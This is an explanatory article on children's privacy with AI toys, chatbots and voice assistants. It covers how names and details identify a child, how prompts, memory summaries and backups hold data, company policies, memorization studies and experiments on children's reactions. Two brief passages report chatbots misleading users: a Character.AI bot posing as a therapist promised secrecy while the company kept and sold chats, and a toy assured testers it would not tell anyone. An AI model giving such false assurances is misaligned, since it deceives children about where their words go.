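# Children's privacy when conversational AI knows their names and personal details

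## Conversational systems for children and what counts as personal information

Children's privacy in conversational AI concerns what these systems learn about the children who use them, who else can see that information, and how long it is kept. A child-facing dialogue system is any system that converses with children in speech or text, whether or not it was built for them. Most current systems produce replies with a large language model, an AI model that has learned to write from large amounts of text. Many also have persistent memory, meaning they store details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, so a child who mentions a new baby brother on Monday may get a question about him on Thursday.

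### Five kinds of system

A general chatbot, of which ChatGPT is the best-known example, answers questions and does tasks on almost any subject. Waters (2025) reported in *OpenAI Developing Teen Version of ChatGPT with Parental Controls* that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has long said it is for people aged 13 and up. In August 2026 the company added a version for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically gives users this version if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI therefore now builds ChatGPT partly for minors, but not for children under 13.

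Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa are often used through a speaker in a shared room, and children use Alexa too. Its newer version, Alexa+, runs on large language models and opened to all US users in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout*. Amazon also sells children's features for Alexa. ConnectSafely, an online-safety group that receives some of its funding from Amazon Kids, describes them in *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*. They include profiles for family members aged 2 to 12 and a Kids mode that only a parent's login can turn off. Whether Alexa counts as a children's product therefore depends on the mode it is in.

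According to eSafety's *Talking to machines*, a survey report from Australia's online safety regulator, companies present AI companions as sources of connection, friendship and emotional support, and AI assistants as functional tools. On Character.AI, for instance, users invent characters with distinct personalities and talk with them. The company did not set out to make a children's service, and in 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

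Companies build AI toys for children. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, defines them in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) as stuffed animals, robots, dolls and voice-activated devices that connect to the internet to simulate conversation. Its researchers tested three, including a cuddly toy called Grem. The age on the box does not always match the intended user, since some toys labelled 13+ are advertised with children aged 3 to 8.

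A social robot is a machine with a body, and usually a camera, that interacts with people in a lifelike way. Miko 3 is a robot for children, and Miko's *Privacy policy* has a separate section on children's information. The Toy Insider's *This AI Robot IS Both Teacher and Companion* lists Miko 3 at $299 for ages 5 and up, with face and voice recognition. Companies are still introducing new models, such as Pubbo, a companion robot for American children that WhalesBot (2026) announced on 10 November.

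These categories overlap. Common Sense Media classifies Miko 3 as an AI toy, but for privacy its sensors matter more than the label. The line between assistant and companion is also less sharp than the marketing suggests. eSafety notes that both now offer memory and personalization. In its survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 78% had used an assistant, and half of those users had turned to one for something personal or social. A child whose parents have ruled out companions may therefore still use an assistant as one.

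### What counts as personal information

Personal information is information that identifies a child or that someone can link to a child, alone or in combination with other facts. Laws define it differently, but company documents give a fair idea of the range. Amazon's *Children's Privacy Disclosure* (2026) lists name, birthdate, contact information, voice, photos, videos, location, activity on the service, and identifiers such as cookies, device serial numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection). A device serial number doesn't describe a child, but it can link many separate conversations to the device in one child's bedroom.

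Information reaches a system by four routes, and they differ in how much control the child or parent has over them.

Children disclose some personal information themselves, including things nobody asked for. Brookings' *Where kids' information goes in an AI world*, a tip sheet for parents, lists health, interests and feelings among the details that platforms can pick up from children's chats. A single remark about a stomach ache is trivial, but the tip sheet warns that repeated collection can build a detailed profile of a child's movements, preferences and thoughts.

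The parent also enters some of the child's personal information, usually before the child first speaks to the system. In the parent dashboard, the app or web page used to manage the system, the parent might enter a first name and date of birth for the child's profile. These entries are typically more accurate than what a five-year-old would say. They are also stored alongside the parent's own account, which may hold a surname, a payment card and a delivery address.

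Sensors record a third part of a child's personal information. A microphone captures the child's voice as well as the words, and Amazon's list of personal information includes voice. Common Sense Media found that some toys listen constantly in bedrooms and playrooms, where a microphone will also pick up siblings and visiting friends. A device can record data without storing it, and company statements rely on this distinction. Amazon says that without a parent's permission, it may process a child's voice recordings to provide certain Alexa features but will not store them. Miko says on its website that it saves no audio recordings and stores no facial recognition data. Families have no easy way to check Miko's claims.

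The last part is what the system infers. For example, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that estimates whether a ChatGPT account likely belongs to someone under 18, whatever age the user has given. *Privacy Risks for Underaged User Groups in LLM-based Conversational Agent Interactions*, by Maidhof, del Val and Such, explains that a company can link separate data points to identify a person and then infer their personality, social characteristics and emotions. It adds that language models can make predictions of sensitive traits, such as religious belief or sexual orientation, more accurate. A child need not have mentioned a trait for the system to infer it, and neither the child nor a parent can refuse an inference they do not know about.

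Inference also complicates deletion. An older review, the Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, describes how a children's robot from the company Embodied handled its camera images. The robot converted them into "Facial Expression Datapoints" on the device and deleted the originals, and Embodied said it kept the datapoints without a record of which user they came from. The datapoints stopped being personal information if nobody could match them to an account. Otherwise, they were still personal information, and a less detailed description of the child's face remained after the images were deleted.

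### What a name does

A name does three different jobs in such a system, and arguments about whether a machine should know it often run them together.

Naming personalization means addressing the child by name, as in "Hello, Maya", and its effect is social. Common Sense Media counts using a child's name and remembering conversations among the features that create emotional bonds between children and toys. Any word the child answers to can serve this purpose, including a nickname or "Captain".

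A name also links records. If "Maya" appears in a toy's stored conversation transcript and in a homework app, someone with both records can guess that they are about the same child. A first name is a weaker link than an account number or device identifier because many children share it, but it works well within one household, where two children rarely have the same first name.

The third use of a name is to identify the child to someone outside the system, and how well it does this depends heavily on what other details accompany it. In a country where 700,000 children are born each year, a first name shared by one child in a hundred leaves 7,000 candidates in each birth year. Adding the exact date of birth cuts them to about 19, and adding the school will usually identify the child.

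The school is so powerful because it shrinks the crowd before any other fact comes into play. Suppose an outsider knows that a child belongs to a school year of 60 pupils and knows the child's birthday. Each of the other 59 pupils has a 364 in 365 chance of having been born on a different day, so the chance that none of them shares the birthday is

(364/365)^59 ≈ 0.85.

School, year group and birthday therefore single out one child in about 85% of cases, even without a name. Among 60 pupils, at least two almost certainly share a birthday, as the familiar birthday puzzle shows, but on average 51 of the 60 share theirs with nobody else in the group. The same calculation for other groups, with the one-in-a-hundred name, gives the following chances that a fact points to only one child.

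| Group the child belongs to | First name alone | Birthday alone | First name and birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of 30 | 75% | 92% | 99.9% |
| School year of 60 | 55% | 85% | 99.8% |
| School year of 240 | 9% | 52% | 99.3% |
| Whole school of 420 | 1% | 32% | 98.9% |

The figures assume that birthdays fall evenly over the year and that names and birthdays are independent. Twins are an exception because they share a birthday but not a first name. A rare first name would sharply raise the figure in the name column. Even with these exceptions, facts that look harmless one at a time are together almost enough to identify a child once someone knows the school.

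Even when only one child fits a set of details, an outsider still needs something to match them against, such as a class list or a relative's public birthday post, though a classmate or neighbour could identify the child from memory. Children easily reveal such details in conversation. Transcripts are usually dated, so a child who tells a toy "it's my birthday tomorrow" has revealed the day and month of their birth, and a complaint about a named teacher may reveal the school and year group. Deleting the child's name from such a transcript therefore protects the child much less than one would expect.

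### Privacy from whom

People who call a system "private" may mean privacy from the company, from strangers or from parents. Privacy from the company depends on what it collects, keeps and uses. Strangers are everyone outside the company and the household, such as hackers, advertisers, other users or a firm that buys the database. Privacy from parents depends on whether they can find out what the child said.

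A promise to keep a chat private from some people can sound like a promise to keep it private from everyone. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recounts a test by two US consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". A fourteen-year-old would probably take that to mean that parents and friends wouldn't find out, and the promise might have held in that sense. But the company kept its users' chats and offered them for sale in bankruptcy.

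Protecting a child's privacy from parents, from the company and from hackers can also involve conflicts. Amazon says that it retains children's Alexa recordings so that parents can review them and the company can improve its service. Parents can only listen to recordings that Amazon has kept, so giving them access also reduces the child's privacy from the company and leaves more for a hacker to steal. With ChatGPT for Teens, parents with linked accounts receive safety notifications in limited high-risk situations, and OpenAI says that it limits what those notifications share. This gives a teenager more privacy from parents than a full transcript would, and Maidhof and colleagues favour alerts and risk ratings over direct access to content for much the same reason. However, the notifications do not reduce what OpenAI holds, and the company's software has to examine the conversation for signs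 of danger in order to send them. Maidhof and colleagues acknowledge that such schemes leave open how to protect the minor's privacy from the guardian and from the provider.

### How a child's position differs from an adult's

Children are in a weaker position than adults when they use chatbots, partly because they understand less of what is happening, although adults also overshare and few read privacy policies. Maidhof and colleagues cite a study of in-app games in which children aged 6 to 10 could recognize an overt threat, such as giving away too much about themselves, but had trouble spotting hidden tracking. This finding fits the four routes well, since a young child may understand that telling a robot an address is risky but not know that the robot can infer anything. The study looked at games, so applying it to language models is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Teenagers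 understand more, but Maidhof and colleagues report that they tend to underestimate risks and take more of them.

Consent also works differently for younger children, because a parent gives it. Amazon addresses its disclosure to the parent, who chooses whether to permit collection from a child under 13. The parent normally decides at set-up, before the child has said the things that will be collected. An adult who regrets a disclosure chose both to permit collection and to share the information. Brookings points out that US federal law has no similar consent requirement for ages 13 to 17, so American teenagers can agree alone to policies that Maidhof and colleagues describe as long, partly complicated and the same for every user.

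A date of birth given at age six is still correct at forty, and an embarrassing or painful confidence may matter more to an adult looking for work than it did to the child. Amazon's disclosure sets no fixed retention period for children's information, which the company keeps for as long as its stated purposes require or the law permits or requires. Records can also outlast the service that created them. Giella reported in November 2026 that, according to the states opposing the Character.AI sale, the assets on offer included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, as well as IP addresses and risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. Someone who confided in one of its characters at 14, in 2024, turns 18 in 2028, and by then the conversation may belong to a company that did not exist when it took place.

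## How a system learns, stores and uses a child's name

When a toy greets a child by name, the name often comes from a form a parent filled in. Miko's set-up form has optional fields for the child's name, photograph, date of birth, and likes and dislikes, and the company says it collects the name partly so that the robot can use it to address the child. According to the *Privacy Policy* (2025) for Bondu, an AI plush toy, parents can also enter the names of family members and pets, so the toy could ask a girl about her brother before she has mentioned him.

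Systems learn other details through conversation. Miko says that its robot may ask for a child's age, preferences and demographic details directly, or infer them from the child's interactions. Children also volunteer information, and Bondu's makers list religious beliefs, ethnic origin and health among the details they may receive through speech.

A toy's microphone also picks up remarks that nobody addressed to the toy. Miko's robot listens for the words "Hey, Miko" and then records until ten seconds after the child stops talking, which is long enough to catch a parent answering from the next room. Bondu's toy has no trigger phrase and processes any speech it detects while it is on. A Bondu account covers only one child, but the toy can also capture siblings' speech. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025) points out that shared family devices blur users' profiles.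 A toy could therefore store a boy's remark as a fact about his sister.

### What happens on each turn

In each turn of the conversation, the child makes a remark and the system replies. Speech-recognition software first converts the recording into text. Buddy.ai, an AI tutor for children, does this on the child's device until a parent consents, whereas Bondu sends the audio to an outside supplier. The company's server then assembles a prompt, the complete text that the language model receives. A prompt typically contains the company's rules for the toy, the child's profile, anything saved from earlier days, the recent lines of the conversation and, at the end, the new remark. The model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech service converts it into speech.

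The model does not change when it answers a child, so it carries nothing over from one turn to the next. If a toy uses a child's name in ten replies, the company's server has normally put that name into ten prompts. The company can therefore stop the toy from using the name by leaving it out of the prompt. As long as the prompt includes the name and another firm runs the model, the company sends that firm the name on every turn.

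Parents can sometimes write part of the prompt. Curio, the company behind the toy Grem, lets them add instructions for the toy in its app, such as asking it to talk more about dinosaurs. A parent who typed "be gentle, her grandfather has just died" would add to the information the company holds about the child.

Different suppliers may handle different steps. BabyMilu (2026), an AI toy company, forwards data to OpenAI to generate replies, then sends the text of each reply to ElevenLabs, which produces the voice. ElevenLabs therefore receives the child's name whenever a reply contains it, though it never receives the child's recording. Bondu says that it processes transcripts on its own cloud servers and does not share them with OpenAI. Miko's policy mentions speech-to-text suppliers but does not name them or its language model. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, US senators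 asked Miko which AI models its products use, which companies receive the data, and what it means by collecting users' "emotional states".

### How memory differs from a transcript

A transcript records what the child and the toy said, word for word. Persistent memory is usually a short summary that a language model writes from the transcript and the server copies into later prompts. Because the summary is short, it can't include everything, and the instructions for what to include often come from another prompt.

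Researchers have published several prompts that instruct a model to record facts about a user. The one in *Tailored to you* (2026) tells the model to be "as granular as possible" and to record, for example, that a user has fond childhood memories of eating fondue, rather than that the user likes fondue. After each later session, the model merges its previous summary with the newest transcript. A prompt reproduced in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) tells the model to record all possible facts about the user and not to skip a message because it looks minor. The prompt in *MemReader* (2026) has the model write memories in the third person, using the person's name if it came up. These are research systems, and a toy company's prompt may tell the model to record less. Still, all three would put a child's passing remark into a lasting record without anyone choosing to save it.

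Better evidence comes from a real product, though its users in this study were adults. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their own data and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96% of their 2,050 saved memories without an explicit request in the user's message, such as "remember" or "note that". The search would have missed requests in unusual words, but it's hard to see those accounting for most of the 96%. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear or an intention. Names appeared in the memories of 63% of participants and health information in those of 35%, even though OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive details unless asked.

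The researchers used a language model to sort the memories into these categories. It agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time on personal data, so the percentages are approximate. They also judged that 84% of the memories were based directly on what the user had said. The other 16% matter more for a child, who is less likely to check the list and correct it.

### Maya's first week

Maya is an invented seven-year-old with an invented toy fox that works much as real products do. Its maker deletes audio after transcription, keeps transcripts until a parent deletes them, and makes nightly backups that it overwrites after 90 days. Another company runs the language model and keeps each prompt for 30 days. On Monday Maya's father types in her first name, her date of birth and "likes foxes". That evening she tells the toy, "I got a star at Hillside today but my brother Leo cried at the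 gate."

The company now has the name of Maya's school, the name of her brother, Leo, and a hint about how he is coping. The prompt also contains Maya's name and age. The reply congratulates Maya and asks whether Leo is all right, and it goes to the voice supplier with both names in it. Meanwhile, an analytics tool, which measures how people use a product, logs a device number and the time.

Suppose Maya has one conversation of 40 turns every evening, and the server sends the whole of that evening's conversation with each turn. The first prompt contains one of her remarks, the second contains two, and so on, so the model provider receives

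1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820

copies of remarks in an evening, although she made only 40. Many systems trim older lines, which lowers the figure. Without trimming, her sentence about Leo goes out 40 times on Monday. From Tuesday the memory summary carries a shortened version of it, in all 240 of the week's remaining prompts.

On Wednesday Leo picks up the toy fox and says he hates swimming. The toy does not distinguish his voice from Maya's, so the summary now records that Maya hates swimming. The following Monday her father presses the button that closes the account and deletes everything in it.

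| Store | After the first turn | After a week | After "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Maya, date of birth, "likes foxes" | The same | Gone from the live database |
| Prompt | Toy's rules, profile, her remark | Toy's rules, profile, memory, that evening's conversation | No new prompts |
| Persistent memory | Empty | "Maya, 7, goes to Hillside. Her brother Leo cries before school. Maya hates swimming." | Gone from the live database |
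| Transcript | One remark and one reply | 280 remarks and replies, some of the remarks Leo's | Gone from the live database |
| Audio files | None once the transcript exists | None | None |
| Parent dashboard | Transcript so far | Full transcript and a weekly summary | Empty, though a summary sent by email stays in her father's inbox |
| Analytics tool | Device number and time | Seven evenings of use, and so a rough bedtime | The same, until the supplier acts on a request to delete |
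| Model provider's servers | One prompt | 280 prompts | 280 prompts, each for 30 days from the day it was sent |
| Backups | None until that night | Profile, memory and transcript | The same, for up to 90 days |

The dashboard mostly displays what other stores contain, so Maya's father can learn very little from an empty dashboard about the copies he could never see. His choice of button also mattered, because deleting only Monday's conversation would have left Hillside and Leo in the memory, and the next prompt would have sent both to the model provider again.

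### What current policies promise

Companies differ most in their policies on how long they keep transcripts and whether they train on them. Miko last updated its policy on 30 March 2026, and Bondu's took effect on 16 September 2025. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May, is the main document for ChatGPT. Curio describes its practice in several articles on its website.

| | Miko | Bondu | Curio | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
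|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects | Name, date of birth, interests, photo, voice, device and IP data | Speech, details from parents, device data, phone's precise location | Speech, which it turns into transcripts | Account details, prompts, uploads, device data, general location |
| Keeps transcripts | As long as the account, "without Personal Data" | Until a parent deletes them, otherwise 12 months after the account closes | 90 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
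| Trains AI models on them | Not on a child's personal data | Rules out voice, gives no rule for transcripts | No | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Main recipients | Suppliers, affiliates, business partners | Speech, cloud, database, analytics and notification suppliers | Kids Web Services, Azure Cognitive Services, an outside AI service | Hosting, analytics, safety and other suppliers, some marketing partners |

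All three toy companies say they delete voice recordings after transcription. Curio also says it keeps transcripts for no more than 90 days, a limit that applies without any action by a parent, and that its outside AI service holds data only until the conversation ends. ChatGPT, which is not meant for children under 13, has looser terms. A seven-year-old who uses it on a parent's phone is using the parent's account, so the parent's memory and training settings apply.

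Bondu says on its security page that it anonymizes conversation data, but its privacy policy says that it ties transcripts to the parent's account and lets the parent read them in full, so they are not anonymous to Bondu. Miko promises to save transcripts without personal data. Software can delete "Maya" fairly reliably because the name is in her profile, but to keep that promise it would also have to recognize that Hillside is a school and Leo a real boy. Miko's privacy policy also says that the IP addresses and device numbers in its logs contain no personal data of the child, yet it lists both among the information Miko collects from children.

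Miko's statements about faces and voices are also confusing. The company says it will store a child's unique face and voice data, and it allows itself to keep biometric data (measurements of the body that can identify a person) for up to three years after the last use. But in its retention schedule, it says that face and wake-word training take place entirely on the robot and that the data never leaves it. The stored data may be only the data on the robot, but parents have to infer this.

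A company's policy also doesn't prove what it does with children's data. Common Sense Media says that data from AI toys often goes to third parties or is used to train AI models. Curio and Miko acknowledge that outside companies receive data, but both deny training AI models on children's data, and parents cannot easily check that denial. Asking the toy doesn't help either, because a language model can produce a promise of secrecy whatever its maker does with the transcript. Santa Clara University describes a toy that assured its testers it wouldn't "tell anyone else" what they told it.

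### Why deletion can be incomplete

A child's name can remain after a parent tries to delete it, most simply because the parent deletes one record and misses another. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that saved memories are stored separately from chats, so deleting a chat can leave behind a memory made from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring a detail up less often but does not delete the source. Uploaded files can also be stored separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, so a school report may outlast the conversation about it. Even a parent who finds and deletes all of these may still see the name come up, because ChatGPT can also use the name on the account.

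Miko says that deleted data may remain in encrypted backups until the company overwrites them, for example every 90 days, and that its staff cannot use those copies in ordinary operations. Miko also tells its suppliers to delete their copies, but relies on them to do so. OpenAI may keep data it receives from BabyMilu's toy for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. It may also keep logs of its own users' deleted memories for up to 30 days.

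Companies also make exceptions to deletion. OpenAI may keep deleted material longer for legal or security reasons, and Miko keeps its record of a parent's consent for eight years after the account closes to prove it had permission. These exceptions are defensible, but the one for de-identified data is more troubling. Miko may strip identifiers from some data instead of deleting it, and OpenAI's 30-day promise does not cover chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. How much de-identification protects a child depends on how well the company removes details like Hillside and Leo, which an outsider cannot judge.

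Many families will put the toy in a cupboard and never press "delete". Bondu's 12-month period begins only when someone closes the account. Miko deletes abandoned accounts, but its timetable is unclear. It calls an account inactive after 24 months without use, and says that it deletes the child's profile 24 months after the account becomes inactive. Read literally, that is four years, although the company's description of its warning email suggests two. If Maya lost interest at seven, her profile might last until she was nine or eleven.

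### What a trained model can reproduce

Training, unlike saving a memory, adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the training text better. A memory about Maya is a line of text that a company can find and erase. If the company had trained a model on her transcript, there would be no such line to erase, because any trace of her would be spread across weights that also encode everything else the model learned.

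That makes removal very difficult. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) explains that traces can persist after a company deletes the original text, until it retrains the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do for every request. Methods for making a model "unlearn" particular data had questionable results on large models, and the researchers knew of no widespread use in industry. In their survey of 211 British adults who used chatbots, only 7% had opted out of training, and many believed that a company could remove their information from a model afterwards. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) cites research showing that people struggle to find ChatGPT's opt-out or use it effectively. Opting out late does not remove information from a model that the company has already trained.

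How much this matters depends on memorization, in which a model stores part of its training text closely enough to reproduce it. Older models did this. GPT-2, for example, reproduced phone numbers and email addresses from its training data, as Maidhof and colleagues recount. The case closest to Maya's is Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot trained on private messages, which Nezhad and colleagues say was accused of leaking addresses and bank details.

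Recent experiments differ on how often language models reproduce personal details from their training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the public training data of Pythia, a family of open models. They gave each model up to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) from just before each item and checked whether it reproduced the item exactly. The largest model tested did so for 13.6% of the items and the smallest for 2.7%. Email addresses were the easiest to recover, at almost 20% for the largest model, and phone numbers were much harder.

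But a model may get an email address right by guessing. If the preceding text contains a person's full name and employer, the address often follows from them. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, therefore measured how much of each answer the prompt had already given away:

overlap = length of the longest stretch shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of the answer.

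One study measured how much of an email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt. If the prompt contains a fax number that shares the first nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.9. Across 32 languages, the largest model tested recovered 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it recovered and 0.50 for those it missed. When the researchers counted only cases with little overlap, the recovery rate fell almost to zero.

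Subramani and colleagues did not remove such clues, so part of their 13.6% may be guesswork. Luo and colleagues used different models, so their result cannot show how large that part is. Both teams also worked with older open models because they needed to see the training data.

For newer commercial models, the public evidence comes mainly from the companies themselves. In *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reported finding no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorized. The detector it used to look for personal information tends to flag too much rather than too little. These results are only partly reassuring because, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains, failing to extract a text does not show that the model never saw it. A given method will not recover everything a model has memorized.

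None of these tests used children's conversations, so any estimate of Maya's risk is an extrapolation. Models memorize repeated text more readily, and her sentence about Leo would probably appear in a training set once, if at all. A stranger would also need to guess roughly what to ask. The chance that a current model would reproduce the sentence seems very low, and much lower than the chance that someone reads it in a stored transcript, where it is kept in plain text alongside her father's account.

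## How children of different ages react when a machine knows their name or their secrets

A child with a talking toy notices that it greets her by name or asks how her brother is, but not the prompts, summaries and backups behind it. She may like the personal attention, ignore it or find it creepy. The best evidence comes from three experiments with children aged 4 to 12, and their results appear to conflict. Children at a state fair did not seem to care whether a voice assistant used their name. Older children reacted more coolly to a robot that revealed a child's hidden choice, yet children of the same age seemed to warm to a robot that remembered earlier conversations. All three experiments predate current language models, and in each a hidden person ran at least part of the machine.

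### Hearing their own name

The most direct test of how children react when a voice assistant uses their name took place at the Minnesota State Fair. For *Children asking questions* (2018), Yarosh, Thompson and colleagues had 87 children and 27 adults try three voice assistants. It was a Wizard of Oz study, so participants believed the assistants were automatic, but a hidden person controlled them. *Of Children and Artificial Intelligence Agents*, an article on Yarosh's website, gives the children's ages as 5 to 12. The article also says that assistants with a persona had a name and said "I", while those without one only asked for a question. Some assistants called the child by name, and others knew nothing about the child.

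Children strongly preferred assistants with a persona. Hearing their own name made no overall difference to their preference, though some found it "creepy" that an assistant knew their name and age. The article doesn't say how many children felt this way or how old they were, and it mentions name and age together, so the name alone may not have bothered them.

*Speech interface reformulations and voice assistant personification preferences of children and parents* (Yuan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019), a later analysis of the same 87 children, found that only the younger children preferred an assistant that used their name. This is compatible with the earlier finding of no overall preference. If 60% of the younger children and 40% of the older ones chose that assistant, and the two groups were the same size, the overall figure would be 50%. A mild preference among younger children could also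 disappear in the average if the older ones were indifferent. "Children don't mind either way" is therefore a poor summary of the study, although the age difference needs some caution because each extra way of dividing a sample makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

The setting also limits how far the result applies to a toy at home. The children were trying to get an answer to a question about the fair, and most had to reword it several times. Knowing a child's name doesn't help an assistant with that task, whereas a bedtime companion that forgot the name might seem rude. Persona and naming could each be present or absent, which makes four combinations, but the study used only three assistants. At least one combination therefore went untested, so the results cannot fully show how a persona changes the effect of a name.

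### Revealing what a child had hidden

In *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, Leite and Lehman (2016) studied how children react when a robot knows something it apparently shouldn't. They gave 28 children aged 4 to 10 a small secret to keep, and avoided personal information so that the children would be comfortable.

Each child first told a story about two cardboard superheroes, Whirlwind and Hot Dog Guy. Then, at another table, while the experimenter's back was turned, the child picked two of five new characters and shut them in a treasure chest for a future storyteller. Every character had a hidden radio tag, which an antenna under the table read continuously. When the child carried the chest away, the two missing signals showed which characters were inside.

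The child then met Jimmy, a robot torso with two hidden operators, one for its movements and one for its speech. Jimmy asked about the child's story and told one of its own. For half the children, Jimmy's story used Whirlwind and Hot Dog Guy, whom the child had just mentioned. For the other half, it used the two characters in the closed chest, and Jimmy said it would pick them "just like you did".

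An accompanying adult, usually a parent, rated the child's reaction at that moment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) without knowing the purpose of the experiment. Among children aged 7 to 10, the average was 4.60 when Jimmy used the familiar characters and 3.29 when it revealed the hidden ones. Among those aged 4 to 6, the averages were almost the same, at 3.88 and 3.80. The older children's average of 3.29 is still slightly positive, so on average they were less pleased but not upset.

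However, the reason may be gender rather than age. Girls' average fell from 4.38 to 3.14, while boys' rose from 3.80 to 4.00. Leite and Lehman note that they could not separate age from gender because only one older boy and one younger girl in the revelation group had an adult who gave a rating. Their averages and standard deviations (a measure of spread) are detailed enough to recover all 25 individual ratings, assuming the adults used whole numbers.

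| | Familiar characters | Hidden characters revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 4 to 6 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 |
| Boys aged 4 to 6 | 3, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Girls aged 7 to 10 | 5, 5, 5 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
| Boys aged 7 to 10 | 3, 5 | 4 |

The boys in the revelation group averaged 4 with a standard deviation of zero, so each scored 4. The ratings of the seven older children in that group, one boy and six girls, add up to 23. Subtracting the boy's 4 leaves 19 for the girls, an average of 3.17.

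The often-quoted comparison for older children compares five children with seven, and only one child in the whole experiment scored below 3. The entire drop in scores came from girls, and nearly all the girls in the revelation group were older. Gender therefore explains the drop at least as well as age does. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right, because the two subgroups that could separate them had only one child each.

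Other measures suggest that the younger children noticed the revelation too. Most children who heard Jimmy name their hidden characters immediately looked at the chest to make sure it was closed. During Jimmy's story, which lasted less than 20 seconds, children in the revelation group looked away from both the robot and the adults 1.17 times on average, compared with 0.25 times in the other group. Leite and Lehman suggest that some may have thought they had done something wrong, such as opening the chest by accident, and felt embarrassed. If so, part of the reaction was guilt rather than a feeling that the robot had pried. They also cite research showing that younger children more often hold back their feelings in front of others, so five-year-olds who looked calm may still have felt some discomfort.

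When the robot, Jimmy, asked about its story, every child politely said it was good. On a rating sheet afterwards, the children whose secret Jimmy had revealed rated its storytelling lower than the other children did. They also liked Jimmy less (3.80 against 4.50 among the younger children, and 4.56 against 5.00 among the older ones), but the overall difference was not statistically significant. With only 28 children, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size, so it doesn't show that children like a robot just as much after it has revealed their secret. It also tested only one revelation, about a fact that mattered little to the child.

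### Remembering earlier conversations

A machine with persistent memory can use what a child told it in earlier conversations. *Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations* (Leite, Pereira and Lehman, 2017) studied this with 67 children aged 4 to 10. Over about an hour, each child had four conversations with a robot called PIPER, with a game or storytelling activity between conversations. A hidden operator moved the robot and chose the menu option closest to each of the child's answers, and software then selected PIPER's lines.

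The researchers compared three versions of PIPER. The forgetful version asked each time what the child had just been doing. The remembering version welcomed the child back and referred to activities they had already discussed. The proactive version did the same and volunteered opinions that matched the child's. It based these opinions on ratings the child had given each activity on a sheet, out of PIPER's sight.

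Every version of PIPER used the name of a familiar character on the child's tag instead of the child's real name. Leite and colleagues used names in every version partly because using them only in the memory versions might have overshadowed every other effect of memory. The experiment therefore cannot show how naming affects children, although its design suggests that the researchers expected a strong effect.

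The children rated how much they liked PIPER on a five-point scale after the first and last conversations.

| Age | Version | After first conversation | After fourth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | Forgetful | 4.14 | 4.64 | +0.50 |
| 4 to 6 | Remembering | 4.39 | 4.31 | −0.08 |
| 4 to 6 | Proactive | 4.82 | 4.64 | −0.18 |
| 7 to 10 | Forgetful | 4.54 | 4.62 | +0.08 |
| 7 to 10 | Remembering | 4.25 | 4.58 | +0.33 |
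| 7 to 10 | Proactive | 3.91 | 4.46 | +0.55 |

Changes in how much children liked the robot differed significantly by age and version. Younger children came to like the forgetful robot more, and older children came to like the two with memory more. The starting scores weaken this evidence of an age difference. Every child had the same first conversation apart from the goodbye, so the differences between versions at that point were probably chance. The two groups that started lowest gained the most. A group that scores low by chance tends to score closer to the average next time, and a group that starts at 4.82 out of 5 has little room to rise. By the end, older children rated the forgetful robot slightly higher than the proactive one.

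The children's behaviour gives somewhat better support for an age difference. Coders watched video of the moments when PIPER's lines differed between versions and marked signs of positive emotion. Among older children, these signs declined more slowly when the robot had memory. Among younger children, they stayed fairly steady with the forgetful robot and declined quickly with the other two, until the final conversation. Two coders agreed only moderately on what counted as positive emotion, so small differences in these results mean little.

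In the final conversation, the proactive robot guessed which activity had been the child's favourite. Children showed positive emotion at 36% of the coded moments with that version, compared with 16% for the remembering robot and 21% for the forgetful one. Only the difference between the proactive and remembering robots was significant. Both age groups responded well to the guess, the younger children more visibly. The remembering robot had also heard enough to guess, but the experiment required it to ask instead. The difference may therefore be due more to how the robot used its memories than to its having them.

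The children also gave a sticker to the robot they thought was smartest. PIPER received 9 of 22 stickers in the forgetful version, 13 in the remembering version and 16 in the proactive one. Leite and colleagues treat this difference as significant, but the usual test on their figures gives about a 7% probability of a difference that large arising by chance, above the customary 5% limit.

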